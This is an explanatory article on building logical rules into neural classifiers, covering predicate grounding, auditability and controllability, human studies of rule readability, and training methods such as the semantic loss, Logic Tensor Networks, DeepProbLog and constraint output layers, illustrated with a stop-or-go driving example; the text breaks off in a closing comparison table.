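# Logical Background Knowledge in Neural Classifiers: What It Adds to Auditing and Control, and Where It Stops

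## Classifiers, predicates and logical rules

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. It learns to do this from labelled examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic knowledge, meaning statements in a formal language that people can read and write. One branch of the field gives classifiers logical rules about their task, for instance that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. These rules are called background knowledge (K in formulas) because people write them before training begins.

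Building logical rules into neural networks predates modern deep learning. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) lists KBANN among the first examples. In this 1989 system, Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell turned hand-written rules into the connections of a network. Rules at that time mostly mapped input features to a class. Most later work applies them to the output, restricting which answers may occur together. The survey's three reasons for using rules are better performance, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance with requirements in safety-critical uses.

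### What a neural classifier outputs

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each category, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, s(a) = eᵃ / (1 + eᵃ), converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. A threshold, usually 0.5, then turns each probability into a yes or a no. Since every category gets its own yes or no, the classifier can report several categories at once, or none. This is called multi-label classification. Where exactly one category applies, as with a handwritten digit, designers replace the sigmoid with softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to one, and the classifier reports the category with the largest one.

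The driving dataset in *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides a multi-label task of realistic size. It has 22 videos of about eight minutes each, with boxes around the road users and traffic lights in every frame. For each box, the classifier has to find the right subset of 41 possible labels. The labels describe who is acting ("cyclist"), what the agent is doing ("turn left") and where ("junction").

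Training uses the same kind of data. A loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the labels that people assigned. The standard choice for multi-label tasks is binary cross-entropy. If the network gives a label probability p, the loss for that label is −log p when the label applies and −log(1 − p) when it does not. The total loss for an example is the sum over all labels. If a box shows a red light and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that label is about 0.11; at 0.1, it is about 2.30. Gradient descent then shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

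Both the loss and the threshold treat every label separately, so a network that puts "red light" at 0.7 and "green light" at 0.6 will report both for the same lamp. Many experiments have also found the probabilities to be poorly calibrated, as Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) note in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*. For example, a network may be correct in noticeably more or fewer than 90% of the cases that it puts at 0.9.

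### The logic that the rules use

Propositional logic deals with variables that are either true or false, written 1 and 0. In a rule for a classifier, each variable stands for one yes-or-no output. Five connectives are enough for nearly everything that follows:

- ¬A ("not A") is true when A is false.
- A ∧ B ("A and B") is true when both are true.
- A ∨ B ("A or B") is true when at least one is true, including when both are.
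- A → B ("if A then B") is false only when A is true and B is false, which makes it equivalent to ¬A ∨ B.
- A ↔ B ("A if and only if B") is true when A and B have the same value.

An assignment gives every variable a value. It satisfies a formula if the formula is true under those values, and violates it otherwise. The traffic-light rule is ¬Red ∨ ¬Green, and of the four possible assignments to these two variables, only the one that makes both true violates it. Any output in which Shark is false satisfies the implication Shark → Fish, whether Fish is true or false.

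Several rules joined by "and" make one formula, and each added rule can only remove assignments. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) gives an example with three outputs: (¬O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ O₃) ∧ (O₁ ∨ ¬O₂ ∨ O₃). The first bracket rules out the assignment 100, the second rules out 010, and the other six remain.

The 41 labels of ROAD-R, a dataset for a real task, allow 2⁴¹ combinations, about 2.2 trillion. The dataset's 243 rules permit 4,985,868 of them, or roughly two in every million. Only one combination is correct for any given box, so a classifier can obey all 243 rules and still give any of almost five million wrong answers.

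### The driving example

A much smaller driving task will serve as the running example. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use it to introduce the field. The input is a dashcam image and the decision is whether the car should stop or go. Between image and decision stand three predicates: green light, red light and pedestrian. A predicate is a named property that the network learns to detect in an input; many papers say "concept" instead. One rule connects the predicates to the decision:

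(Pedestrian ∨ Red) ↔ Stop

In words, the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and "go" is ¬Stop. The three predicates have eight combinations of values, and the rule assigns "stop" to six of them and "go" to the two with neither a pedestrian nor a red light.

The classifier has two parts. A predicate network (called a "concept extractor" in many papers) maps the image to a probability for each predicate, and an inference layer uses the rule to derive the label from the predicates. Suppose the predicate network assigns a probability of 0.9 to red light and 0.2 to pedestrian. If the inference layer treats the predicates as independent, the chance that the scene contains neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. Other designs handle the rule differently, and some use it only as a penalty during training.

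The rule does not include the green light, so that predicate's value does not affect the decision. Its "if and only if" is stronger than the condition in some other papers. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) require only that a pedestrian or a red light implies "stop". A car that never moved would satisfy that version on every image, because the formula allows stopping when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light.

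The example is a simplified version of a real dataset, BDD-OIA, which Xu, Yang and colleagues built from 22,924 five-second clips of busy traffic for *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Crowdworkers labelled each clip with the acceptable actions, chosen from four, and explanations for them, chosen from 21, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: person". Versions for rule-based classifiers vary in size. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), classifiers predict four actions from 20 interrelated predicates. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses six predicates and a choice between stopping and driving forward.

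### Labelled outputs and unlabelled predicates

ROAD-R and the driving example both attach logical rules to a neural network that analyzes traffic scenes, and the literature often discusses such tasks together. The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues covers them with a single definition, in which the correct answers for the training data may be "possibly partially specified", but it matters a great deal which part is missing.

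People annotated all 41 labels in ROAD-R, and the rules restrict how those labels may combine. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) formally defines this setting as one where the training data give the correct value of every output variable and every training label satisfies the rules. ROAD-R meets the second condition because any rule that a human label violated was removed by hand. This excluded the sensible rule that nothing moves towards and away from the car at the same time, because errors in the annotations broke it. The rules supplement the labels, which already provide a training signal for each output.

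In its usual form, the driving example provides only the images and the decisions. The predicates have no labels, and only the rule connects them to the training data. Buleshnyi and colleagues call this "learning from distant supervision", as opposed to "learning with constraints". In the standard laboratory version, the network receives images of two handwritten digits and learns from their sum alone, with the rule that the sum equals the first digit plus the second. Marconato and colleagues describe unlabelled predicates as the normal case for classifiers of this design, since annotating every predicate in every image can be expensive. For BDD-OIA, however, Xu and colleagues collected human annotations for the explanations and trained their own network on them, so researchers who omit these annotations are choosing to imitate a shortage that the original dataset does not have.

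A reader cannot tell from the formula alone which setting applies. The rule against simultaneous red and green is one of the 243 in ROAD-R, where it restricts two annotated outputs. Song and Hoehndorf use the same rule as their worked example, but for predicates that nobody has annotated. They take their technique for processing such rules from earlier work on fully labelled classifiers, and state explicitly that they are applying it in a different setting. A result from one setting may not hold in the other, and the difference is easy to overlook in papers that refer only to "learning with logical constraints".

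Without labels, a predicate's meaning is open to question. In ROAD-R, by contrast, "red traffic light" refers to something annotators marked in the training videos. If the corresponding output responded to pedestrians instead, it would repeatedly fail to match the annotations, which would increase the loss. This protection is imperfect because annotators make mistakes and a network can learn a cue that merely accompanies red lights, but comparing its outputs with fresh annotations can expose many such faults.

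In the driving example, the name "red light" occurs only in the rule. Training rewards any behaviour of the predicates that makes the rule yield the right decision, and swapping "pedestrian" and "red" in the rule does not change its meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues give a simpler example with digits, in which the label 5 on an image of a 2 next to a 3 fits the readings 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 4 and 1, or 5 and 0 as well as it fits the correct one. More examples can rule out some of these readings, but in the driving task a network can confuse pedestrians with red lights even when the data are complete.

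### Valid, correct and well grounded

It takes three separate notions to describe how such a classifier can succeed or fail.

A valid output breaks none of the rules, which can be checked from the output and the rules alone. A correct output matches the true answer for the input, which is the whole set of labels in ROAD-R and the decision to stop or go in the driving example. Grounding is the link between a predicate's name and what the network detects when the predicate fires. The predicate "red light" is well grounded if it fires exactly when the scene contains a red light.

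Take an image of a pedestrian on a crossing with no traffic light in view. The car should stop, and only the pedestrian predicate should fire. These are five outputs that a network might give if it predicted the predicates and the decision separately:

| Predicates that fire | Decision | Valid? | Decision correct? | Predicates right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
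| None | Go | Yes | No | No |
| Red light | Stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian | Go | No | No | Yes |
| None | Stop | No | Yes | No |

An inference layer that applies the rule strictly makes the last two rows impossible, because it computes the decision from the predicates. The row in which no predicate fires and the car goes is still possible, and it is the most dangerous of the five. In that row, the network has failed to detect the pedestrian but the layer has applied the rule correctly, so a person who saw only the output would find nothing wrong.

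Marconato and colleagues discuss the case in which the car is right to stop and the output is valid, but the red-light predicate fires in a scene with no red light, so the explanation for stopping is false. They add that bad grounding does not affect validity, because the inference layer makes the decision fit whatever predicates it receives. It need not affect accuracy either, as long as the confused predicates lead to the same decision.

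One misclassified image does not show that a predicate is badly grounded, because any detector makes occasional errors. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues count the predicates' meanings as correct only if the network's probabilities for them equal the true ones on every possible image. No real network meets that standard exactly, so in practice grounding is a matter of degree. A red-light predicate that fires on one pedestrian in a thousand is a slightly unreliable detector of red lights. If it fires on nearly every pedestrian, it is misnamed, because it detects "pedestrian or red light".

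## The argument that fixed rules allow inspection and control

Advocates of rule-based classifiers promise that a person can both find out how the classifier decides and change what it does. A system can have either property without the other, so they need separate names.

Auditability is how far a person can tell, from the rules and the predicates, why the classifier decides as it does and whether it will go wrong. Controllability is how far a person can change its behaviour as intended by editing the rules or the predicate values. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo has some controllability but little auditability. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can give it new game rules, but that a neural network nobody can read evaluates which moves are promising. AlphaGeometry, which searches for geometry proofs, is easier to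 audit than to control. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates it high on traceability, because a reader can check every step of a finished proof, and low on correction, because repairing a failed search means retraining the network that guides it.

Accuracy, the share of test examples a model gets right, does not show what kinds of mistakes the model makes. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto for stating rules before building a model, gives a medical example. The researchers trained several kinds of model on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The ten-year risk cannot be lower than the five-year risk, since the longer period includes the shorter. The neural networks broke this rule at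 least once for over 99% of patients. Random forests, a method based on decision trees, broke it for about 20%, the fewest of all, but scored worst on the researchers' measure of performance.

A plausible explanation does not make a classifier auditable either, because it may describe a different process from the one that produced the decision. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP explain a trained network by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour around a single decision. *AtomEx* (2026) reports a user study in which people studied a scorecard that approximated an image classifier, then predicted the classifier's yes-or-no answers on new photos. They matched the classifier on 60.4% of the photos, somewhat better than guessing. On photos where the scorecard and the classifier disagreed, they matched it only 30.0% of the time, worse than guessing, because they followed the scorecard.

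Finally, an organisation can pass an audit that never examines the classifier. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 require procedures for managing risk, and an auditor can confirm that these exist without looking at any of the classifier's decisions. Guo and colleagues call it "audit washing" when such a check replaces a technical one.

### Four premises

The argument for rules depends on four premises, each of which could turn out to be false for a particular classifier.

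1. **People can read the rules.** Knowing the symbols is not enough, since a reader has to work out what the rules allow and forbid. The premise fails for any group of readers who study the rules and still cannot tell which outputs are possible.
2. **The classifier really uses the rules.** If someone can delete a rule and every output stays the same, including those the rule ought to affect, the premise is false.
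3. **Each predicate means what its name says.** A "red light" predicate that regularly fires on something else refutes this. Finding out takes images in which a person has marked the red lights.
4. **The rules are true and cover the cases that matter.** Counterexamples are scenes in which obeying the rules gives the wrong decision, and harmful outputs that no rule excludes.

Suppose all four hold in the driving example, where the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. When the car stops, a person can look up which predicate fired and trace the decision to, for example, a red light. The rule also prevents the car from driving on when the network has detected a pedestrian. Someone who wants the car to stop for fallen trees as well can add "obstacle" to the rule if the network already has that predicate.

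Each of these abilities is lost if a premise it depends on fails. One common technique, the semantic loss, uses the rule only as a penalty during training. Marconato and colleagues explain that the trained network then predicts the decision directly, without using the rule. Like the scorecard in *AtomEx*, the rule may describe the network well, but this isn't guaranteed, and editing the rule has no effect until someone retrains the network. If the third premise fails, the trace leads to a red light when the network was reacting to a pedestrian. If the fourth fails, the car may faithfully follow a rule that leaves out ambulances.

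The premises also need different kinds of evidence. An engineer can settle the second by looking at how the classifier computes its output. The first requires experiments on readers, and the fourth requires knowledge of traffic. The rules provide no evidence for the third, because a formula has the same logical properties whatever its predicates detect.

The argument is weaker for classifiers like those trained on ROAD-R. Their rules do not derive labels from anything more basic, so they are better suited to forbidding outputs than to tracing decisions. If the rules are enforced at output, they can explain why "green light" does not appear alongside "red light", but not why the network chose "red light".

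### Why the rules come before training

"Fixed" here means that people write the rules and may revise them, but training does not change them. The advantage is that people can review a rule, keep dated versions of it and test it separately before any network exists.

The driving rule has three predicates and one decision, so its truth table has 16 rows, which a person can check in a few minutes without any images. The same check exposes the flaw in the weaker version of the rule, which a car could satisfy by never moving. The result holds however often the engineers retrain the network. For longer lists of rules, a program called a satisfiability solver can search for contradictions. Rules learned in training are less useful as an independent standard, because a flaw in the data may affect both the rules and the network.

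In their manifesto, Giunchiglia and colleagues want developers to state the rules first and consult them at every later stage, as software engineers do with requirements. During data collection, annotators would see only the label combinations that the rules permit. During testing, developers would check every rule and either revise any that the model broke or have another part of the system handle it. When the model does something unexpected, they would check whether the rules were right before examining the data. Giunchiglia and colleagues assume that some rules will change along the way, because developers rarely know them all at the outset.

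The proposal for annotators has a drawback that the manifesto does not discuss. If annotators can only enter labels that fit the rules, no annotation can contradict a mistaken rule, so the data can no longer be used to check premise 4.

### Measurement and design intent

The manifesto's measurements cover models trained without rules. They are good evidence that ordinary training does not produce compliance, but they do not test the proposed development process, so the argument for that process still rests on its design.

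Marconato and colleagues list four benefits of classifiers that combine a predicate network with rules. The first is performance, meaning that they can learn from raw inputs such as images, as other neural networks do. The second is validity, or compliance with the rules. For designs that apply the rules strictly when computing the output, compliance can be proved mathematically, without experiments. The third is reusability, since a predicate network trained for one task can serve in another. The fourth is interpretability, the benefit closest to auditability, which means that users can inspect the predicates and the steps that lead from them to the decision. Marconato and colleagues add that reusability and interpretability both depend on correct grounding, which is premise 3. The design alone does not ensure correct grounding, so the inspection benefit is conditional.

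Guo and colleagues are more confident. They define auditing as the "architectural capacity to inspect, verify, and correct a system's internal reasoning", and argue that combining networks with symbolic rules provides it. Drawing on 150 eligible papers, they rate five families of systems as low, medium or high on verification, traceability and correction. Systems that first detect predicates and then reason from them are rated high for traceability and correction, but low for verification because nobody can guarantee that the network will recognise a red wing in every light. The ratings are based on how each design is supposed to work, not on trials with auditors. Guo and colleagues also note that formal reasoning traces appear in only a small fraction of the literature, and that a system may reach correct answers by a different route from the one in its trace.

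Guo and colleagues report that clinicians' trust rises from about 67% to 94% when they receive neuro-symbolic explanations instead of purely neural ones. They attribute this finding to multiple studies but cite only one. Trust would be a poor measure of auditability in any case, because an auditor needs to distrust the model when it is wrong. Explanations also seem to raise trust fairly easily. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), an experiment on software that searches for good settings, trust increased whether people received the explanation as rules, as pictures or in ordinary language.

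Other advocates acknowledge limits to this argument. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, a 2026 conference tutorial, write that symbolic constraints put norms into a "human-auditable form" and lead to "more controllable systems". They also warn that someone still has to choose the constraints and resolve conflicts between them, and they call for benchmarks that measure the quality of explanations. Chiatti and colleagues, who include several leading researchers in the field, place systems on scales for assurances and for communication between user and system. They say that their treatment is qualitative and that the scales lack concrete metrics.

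### Experiments on people

The belief that people can read logical rules went largely untested for years. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic formulas interpretable. None had tested the formulas on anyone except its own authors.

They then ran such a test with 62 people, some of whom knew formal logic well. Each participant saw a grid-based game of capture the flag and a formula restricting how a robot team could move. They had to decide whether the formula guaranteed a win, allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants also leaned towards approval, and were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed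 a loss. People with a background in formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Temporal logic describes sequences of events and is harder to read than the propositional rules in most classifiers, so the 45% figure does not apply to a rule as short as the one in the driving example. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because an auditor's main job is to notice what a set of rules fails to prevent.

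A similar tendency appears with simpler rules. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught 99 people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from examples with a trace of the rules that applied. Participants then classified new cases without help, and got 82% right when the correct answer was "yes" but 70% when it was "no". They made fewer errors when the trace had merged details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud" for a plant's habitat, and answered faster when it had also left out irrelevant attributes. The overall effect of the trace's form on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and every group received some form of trace, so the experiment does not show whether a trace is better than none. The effect on speed is consistent with an earlier 100-person study, cited in *A Comprehensive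 Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

Neither experiment involved a neural network. Very few studies test the whole argument by giving people a neural classifier with its hand-written rules and measuring whether the rules help them judge it. The closest studies use concept bottleneck models. These models also detect named predicates first, but they compute the label with a formula learned from data, and their predicates usually have human annotations.

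Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 dermatology specialists who diagnosed skin conditions and 104 lay people who played blackjack. People with access to the predicates made decisions closer to the model's, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate, and some participants trusted the model when they should not have. Only 23 of the 52 lay players who could change predicate values ever did so.

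Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, found a more encouraging result in the larger of their two studies. They asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and tested whether a model that was wrong on two of every ten emails helped them. People working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw the model's answer were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw its six predicates were right 83% of the time, which was not a significant improvement over seeing the answer alone. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the predicates were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

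That comparison nearly measures auditability, because it is about whether people notice when a model is wrong. The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.047), and the conditions were favourable, with only six predicates on the screen, each learned from labelled examples. Across both studies, with 705 participants in total, Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the predicates themselves and actively try out changes to them.

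## How rules are built into a neural classifier

Whether a classifier uses its rules depends on where its engineers put them. They can add the rules to the loss function, where the rules affect only training. They can make the rules part of the calculation that turns the network's numbers into an answer. Or they can train the network as usual and use the rules to correct its answers afterwards.

We can compare the methods on one dashcam frame labeled "stop". The predicate network gives red light a probability of 0.9 and pedestrian 0.2. The rule is (Pedestrian ∨ Red) ↔ Stop, which reduces to Pedestrian ∨ Red for this label. In some designs, the network also predicts the decision directly. For those, we assume it gives "stop" a probability of only 0.3, so without correction the system would report a red light and drive on.

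### The semantic loss

Suppose someone set each predicate to true or false at random, using the network's probabilities. The result would satisfy the rule with some probability, and the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it for a formula α and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to a constant factor, as

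L(α, p) = −log Σ (∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pⱼ))

The sum runs over every assignment that satisfies α. Within each assignment, i ranges over the true variables and j over the false ones.

Three assignments satisfy Pedestrian ∨ Red. If we assume the predicates are independent, a red light alone has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, both together have 0.18, and a pedestrian alone has 0.02. The total is 0.92, so the semantic loss is −log 0.92, or about 0.083. If the label had been "go", only the assignment that makes both predicates false would fit. Its probability is 0.08, so the loss would be about 2.53.

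Xu and colleagues derived this formula from a list of requirements and proved that only the formula and its multiples meet them all. One requirement is that a stricter rule never has a lower loss, so logically equivalent formulas always have the same loss. Another is that a rule consisting of a single variable gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which makes a human label a special case of a rule.

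During training, engineers multiply the semantic loss by a weight they choose and add it to the usual loss. In the example, gradient descent then raises the probability of red light and also, an eighth as strongly, that of pedestrian. It raises the probability of pedestrian even when there is no pedestrian in the image, because a pedestrian would also explain the label.

The trained network no longer uses the rule, so its output can still contradict it, for example by giving "red light" 0.9 and "stop" 0.3 on the same image. Marconato and colleagues point out that even a semantic loss of zero on the training data might not carry over to new images.

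### Fuzzy logic and Logic Tensor Networks

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, with a truth value from 0 to 1. Engineers can treat the network's outputs as truth values, use them to compute how true a rule is, and penalise any shortfall from 1. For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues added up 1 − t(r) over all 243 rules, where t(r) is the truth value of rule r, and multiplied the sum by a weight α. As α grows without limit, the penalty approaches a hard constraint.

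"Not A" usually becomes 1 − a, but there are several ways to define "or". Giunchiglia and colleagues tried the three standard ones, which give different results on the example:

| Logic | A ∨ B | Truth value | Effect of red light | Effect of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gödel | max(a, b) | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, a + b) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

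The last two columns contain the derivatives, which measure how fast the truth value rises as the network raises each predicate. They determine what the network learns from this image. Product logic strengthens both predicates, as the semantic loss does. Gödel logic strengthens only the red light. With Łukasiewicz logic the image has no effect, because 0.9 + 0.2 exceeds 1 and the rule counts as fully true. It would also count as fully true at 0.5 and 0.5, when the network is completely uncertain about both predicates.

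A rule's truth value also depends on how the rule is worded. "There is a red light, or there is no red light but there is a pedestrian" is logically equivalent to "there is a red light or a pedestrian". However, product logic gives the first a truth value of 0.902 and the second 0.92, and Łukasiewicz logic gives them 0.90 and 1.00. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare their loss with a fuzzy one. They wrote the rule "exactly one class applies" in two reasonable ways. One had a truth value of 1 whatever the network's output, and the other stayed within 0.01 of that, so neither was useful for training.

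Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) base the framework in *Logic Tensor Networks* on fuzzy logic. Each predicate is a function, typically a neural network, that returns a truth value, and training adjusts these functions to make the formulas as true as possible. They call the link between a symbol and its function "grounding". By this definition, a predicate always has a grounding, even if its function detects the wrong thing.

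Their language also allows rules about all objects of a kind, such as "every person has a friend that is Italian". To score such a rule, the program has to combine many truth values into one. A common formula, which *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies to records such as loan applications, is

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

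where u₁ to uₙ are the truth values for the individual cases and p sets the strictness. If a rule is completely true of nine images and completely false of the tenth, the result is 0.90 for p = 1, 0.68 for p = 2 and 0.21 for p = 10. A high p therefore makes training concentrate on the exceptions, which is helpful if they are the network's mistakes and harmful if they are errors in the labels.

Unlike a classifier trained with a plain penalty, a Logic Tensor Network still uses the rules after training. According to Marconato and colleagues, it first takes the most probable combination of predicates, then picks the label that best satisfies the rules. In the example, it predicts a red light and no pedestrian, then picks the label "stop". The result can still break a rule, because the combination itself may be invalid, as when the network predicts that the same light is both red and green, which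 no choice of label can fix.

### Reasoning layers in DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog is a programming language for classifiers that reason with probabilities. It extends ProbLog, in which a programmer writes facts with probabilities and rules for deriving other facts from them. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) adds one feature to ProbLog, the neural predicate, whose probability comes from a neural network instead of the programmer.

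ProbLog treats every combination of true and false facts as a possible world. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all worlds in which it follows from the rules. For a label y and an image x, this amounts to

p(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ p(c | x)

where the sum covers every combination of predicates c that is consistent with y under the rules, and Z makes the label probabilities add up to one. "Stop" follows in the same three worlds as before, so it gets 0.92 and "go" gets 0.08.

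Training maximises the probability of the correct label by minimising its negative logarithm, here −log 0.92, which is also the semantic loss for this image. Marconato and colleagues note that the two methods have the same effect on the predicate network when training succeeds completely. The methods differ after training because DeepProbLog still derives the decision from the predicates and assigns zero probability to any decision that the rules exclude.

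In the digit-sum task, six of the hundred possible digit pairs fit a sum of 5, and training increases their combined probability. Manhaeve and colleagues stress that the trained digit reader can also be used to add longer numbers without further training, because only the rule has to change.

To answer a query, the program first finds the relevant rules and facts, running the neural network on the image whenever it reaches a neural predicate. *DeepProbLog* (2018) explains that the program then rewrites these rules and facts as one propositional formula and compiles the formula into a circuit that quickly computes the query's probability.

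### Abductive learning

Abduction means reasoning backwards from a result to a possible cause. In abductive learning, the program starts from the correct label and looks for predicate values that would explain it. As Marconato and colleagues describe it, the program takes the network's most probable combination of predicate values and checks whether the rules give the correct label for it. If not, the program searches for the closest combination that gives the correct label. It then trains the network on the resulting combination as if a person had annotated it.

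In the example, the network's best guess is a red light and no pedestrian. That guess already explains the label "stop", so it becomes the training target, and training lowers the pedestrian probability from 0.2 towards zero. With the same image, rule and label, the semantic loss would raise that probability.

If the network had given red light a probability of 0.4 and pedestrian 0.2, its most probable output would be that neither is present, which contradicts "stop". Changing either predicate to true would fix this. The two changes are equally distant if the program counts only the number of changes, but if it also uses the probabilities, it selects red light. Marconato and colleagues remark that the choice of distance biases what the network learns.

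The search in abductive learning does not have to be differentiable, so engineers can use any reasoning program and don't need a fuzzy version of the rules. However, Marconato and colleagues warn that abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks are more likely to get stuck in a poor solution than methods that sum over all combinations.

Both methods also use only one combination of predicates at test time, which can change the decision. Suppose that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and that each independently has a probability of 0.4. The most probable combination, at 0.36, is that neither is present, so a classifier that uses only that combination drives on. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the other three combinations, which gives "stop" a probability of 0.64, so the car stops.

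### Output layers that guarantee validity

Other designs add a final layer that cannot produce an output that violates the rules. They suit tasks like ROAD-R, where the rules restrict human-annotated labels. They also work for the driving example if the network predicts the decision alongside the predicates.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, compute the probability of a complete output y for an input x as

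p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is a distribution that the network learns, c is 1 if the output obeys the rules and 0 if it does not, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Invalid outputs get a probability of exactly zero. If q treats the parts of each output as independent and gives "stop" a probability of 0.3, the valid outputs in which the car stops have a combined probability of 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.276. The only valid output in which it goes has a probability of 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056. After rescaling, "stop" has a probability of 0.83, and the most probable single output is a red light, no pedestrian and "stop".

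The layer can also resolve the contradiction in the opposite direction. If the network had given "stop" a probability of only 0.05, the most probable valid output would be no red light, no pedestrian and "go". The network would still put the red light at 0.9, but the layer would drop it from the output and the car would drive on. Training with the layer should make such conflicts rarer, since q can learn that red lights and stopping occur together. Ahmed and colleagues consider this ability to represent correlations one of the main advantages over layers that treat each label separately.

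*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) describes CCN, a system with a layer that adds classes to the network's output until it satisfies the rules. With the rule Red → Stop, such a layer would raise "stop" to at least the value of "red light", so the car would stop whether the network had scored "stop" at 0.3 or 0.05. CCN cannot handle all the rules in ROAD-R, because each of its rules must have at least one positive label and most of ROAD-R's rules only forbid combinations. Its successor, *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, accepts any propositional formula. It applies several inference rules in the output layer and adapts the cross-entropy loss to match, so the network learns with the layer in place.

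PiShield is a software package that makes such layers available for the popular PyTorch library. As Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, describe it, an engineer supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one requirement per line. If the outputs are pedestrian, red light and stop, in that order, the file for the driving rule would be:

```
not y_0 or y_2
not y_1 or y_2
y_0 or y_1 or not y_2
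```

The package also accepts linear inequalities, which could be used to require that a patient's ten-year risk of diabetes is no lower than the five-year risk. Engineers can include the layer during training or add it to a trained network, even one whose internals they cannot access.

### Correcting a finished network

The simplest method is to train the network without the rules and apply them only to its outputs. Ledaguenel and colleagues' version, semantic conditioning at inference, selects the most probable output that satisfies the rules, using the same formula as a semantic probabilistic layer with independent outputs.

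They prove that this correction never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the network's most probable output is correct and obeys the rules, it is also the most probable of the valid outputs. The proof assumes that the true labels always obey the rules, so a mistaken rule can invalidate the guarantee. Because the rules aren't used in training, engineers can replace them without retraining the network.

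For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues instead used a solver to find a valid output that changes the network's labels as little as possible. Their first version counted every change equally. For the contradictory output "red light, no pedestrian, go", this gives a tie, because the solver can fix it with one change, either by changing "go" to "stop" or by deleting the red light. Equal weighting made the detectors slightly worse than no repair, so the team also tried weighting each label by how reliably the network detects it and how confident the network is. If the labels are equally reliable, deleting a red light scored at 0.9 counts as a larger change than switching "go" to "stop" when "stop" scored 0.3, so the solver makes the switch and the car stops.

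These corrections need a network that has already learned the outputs from labels. In the usual driving task, where nobody has annotated the predicates, a rule applied only after training cannot help the network learn what a red light looks like. The semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks, DeepProbLog and abductive learning can help it learn this, because they use the rule to turn the label "stop" into a training signal for the predicates.

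### Guarantees and costs

| Method | Valid output guaranteed? | Rules used after training? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | No | No | Exact probabilities during training |
| Fuzzy penalty | No | No | Low: one truth value per rule |
| Logic Tensor Networks | No | Yes | Low per step, but training may get stuck |
| DeepProbLog | Yes | Yes | Exact probabilities during training and use |
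| Abductive learning | Yes | Yes | A search for each training example |
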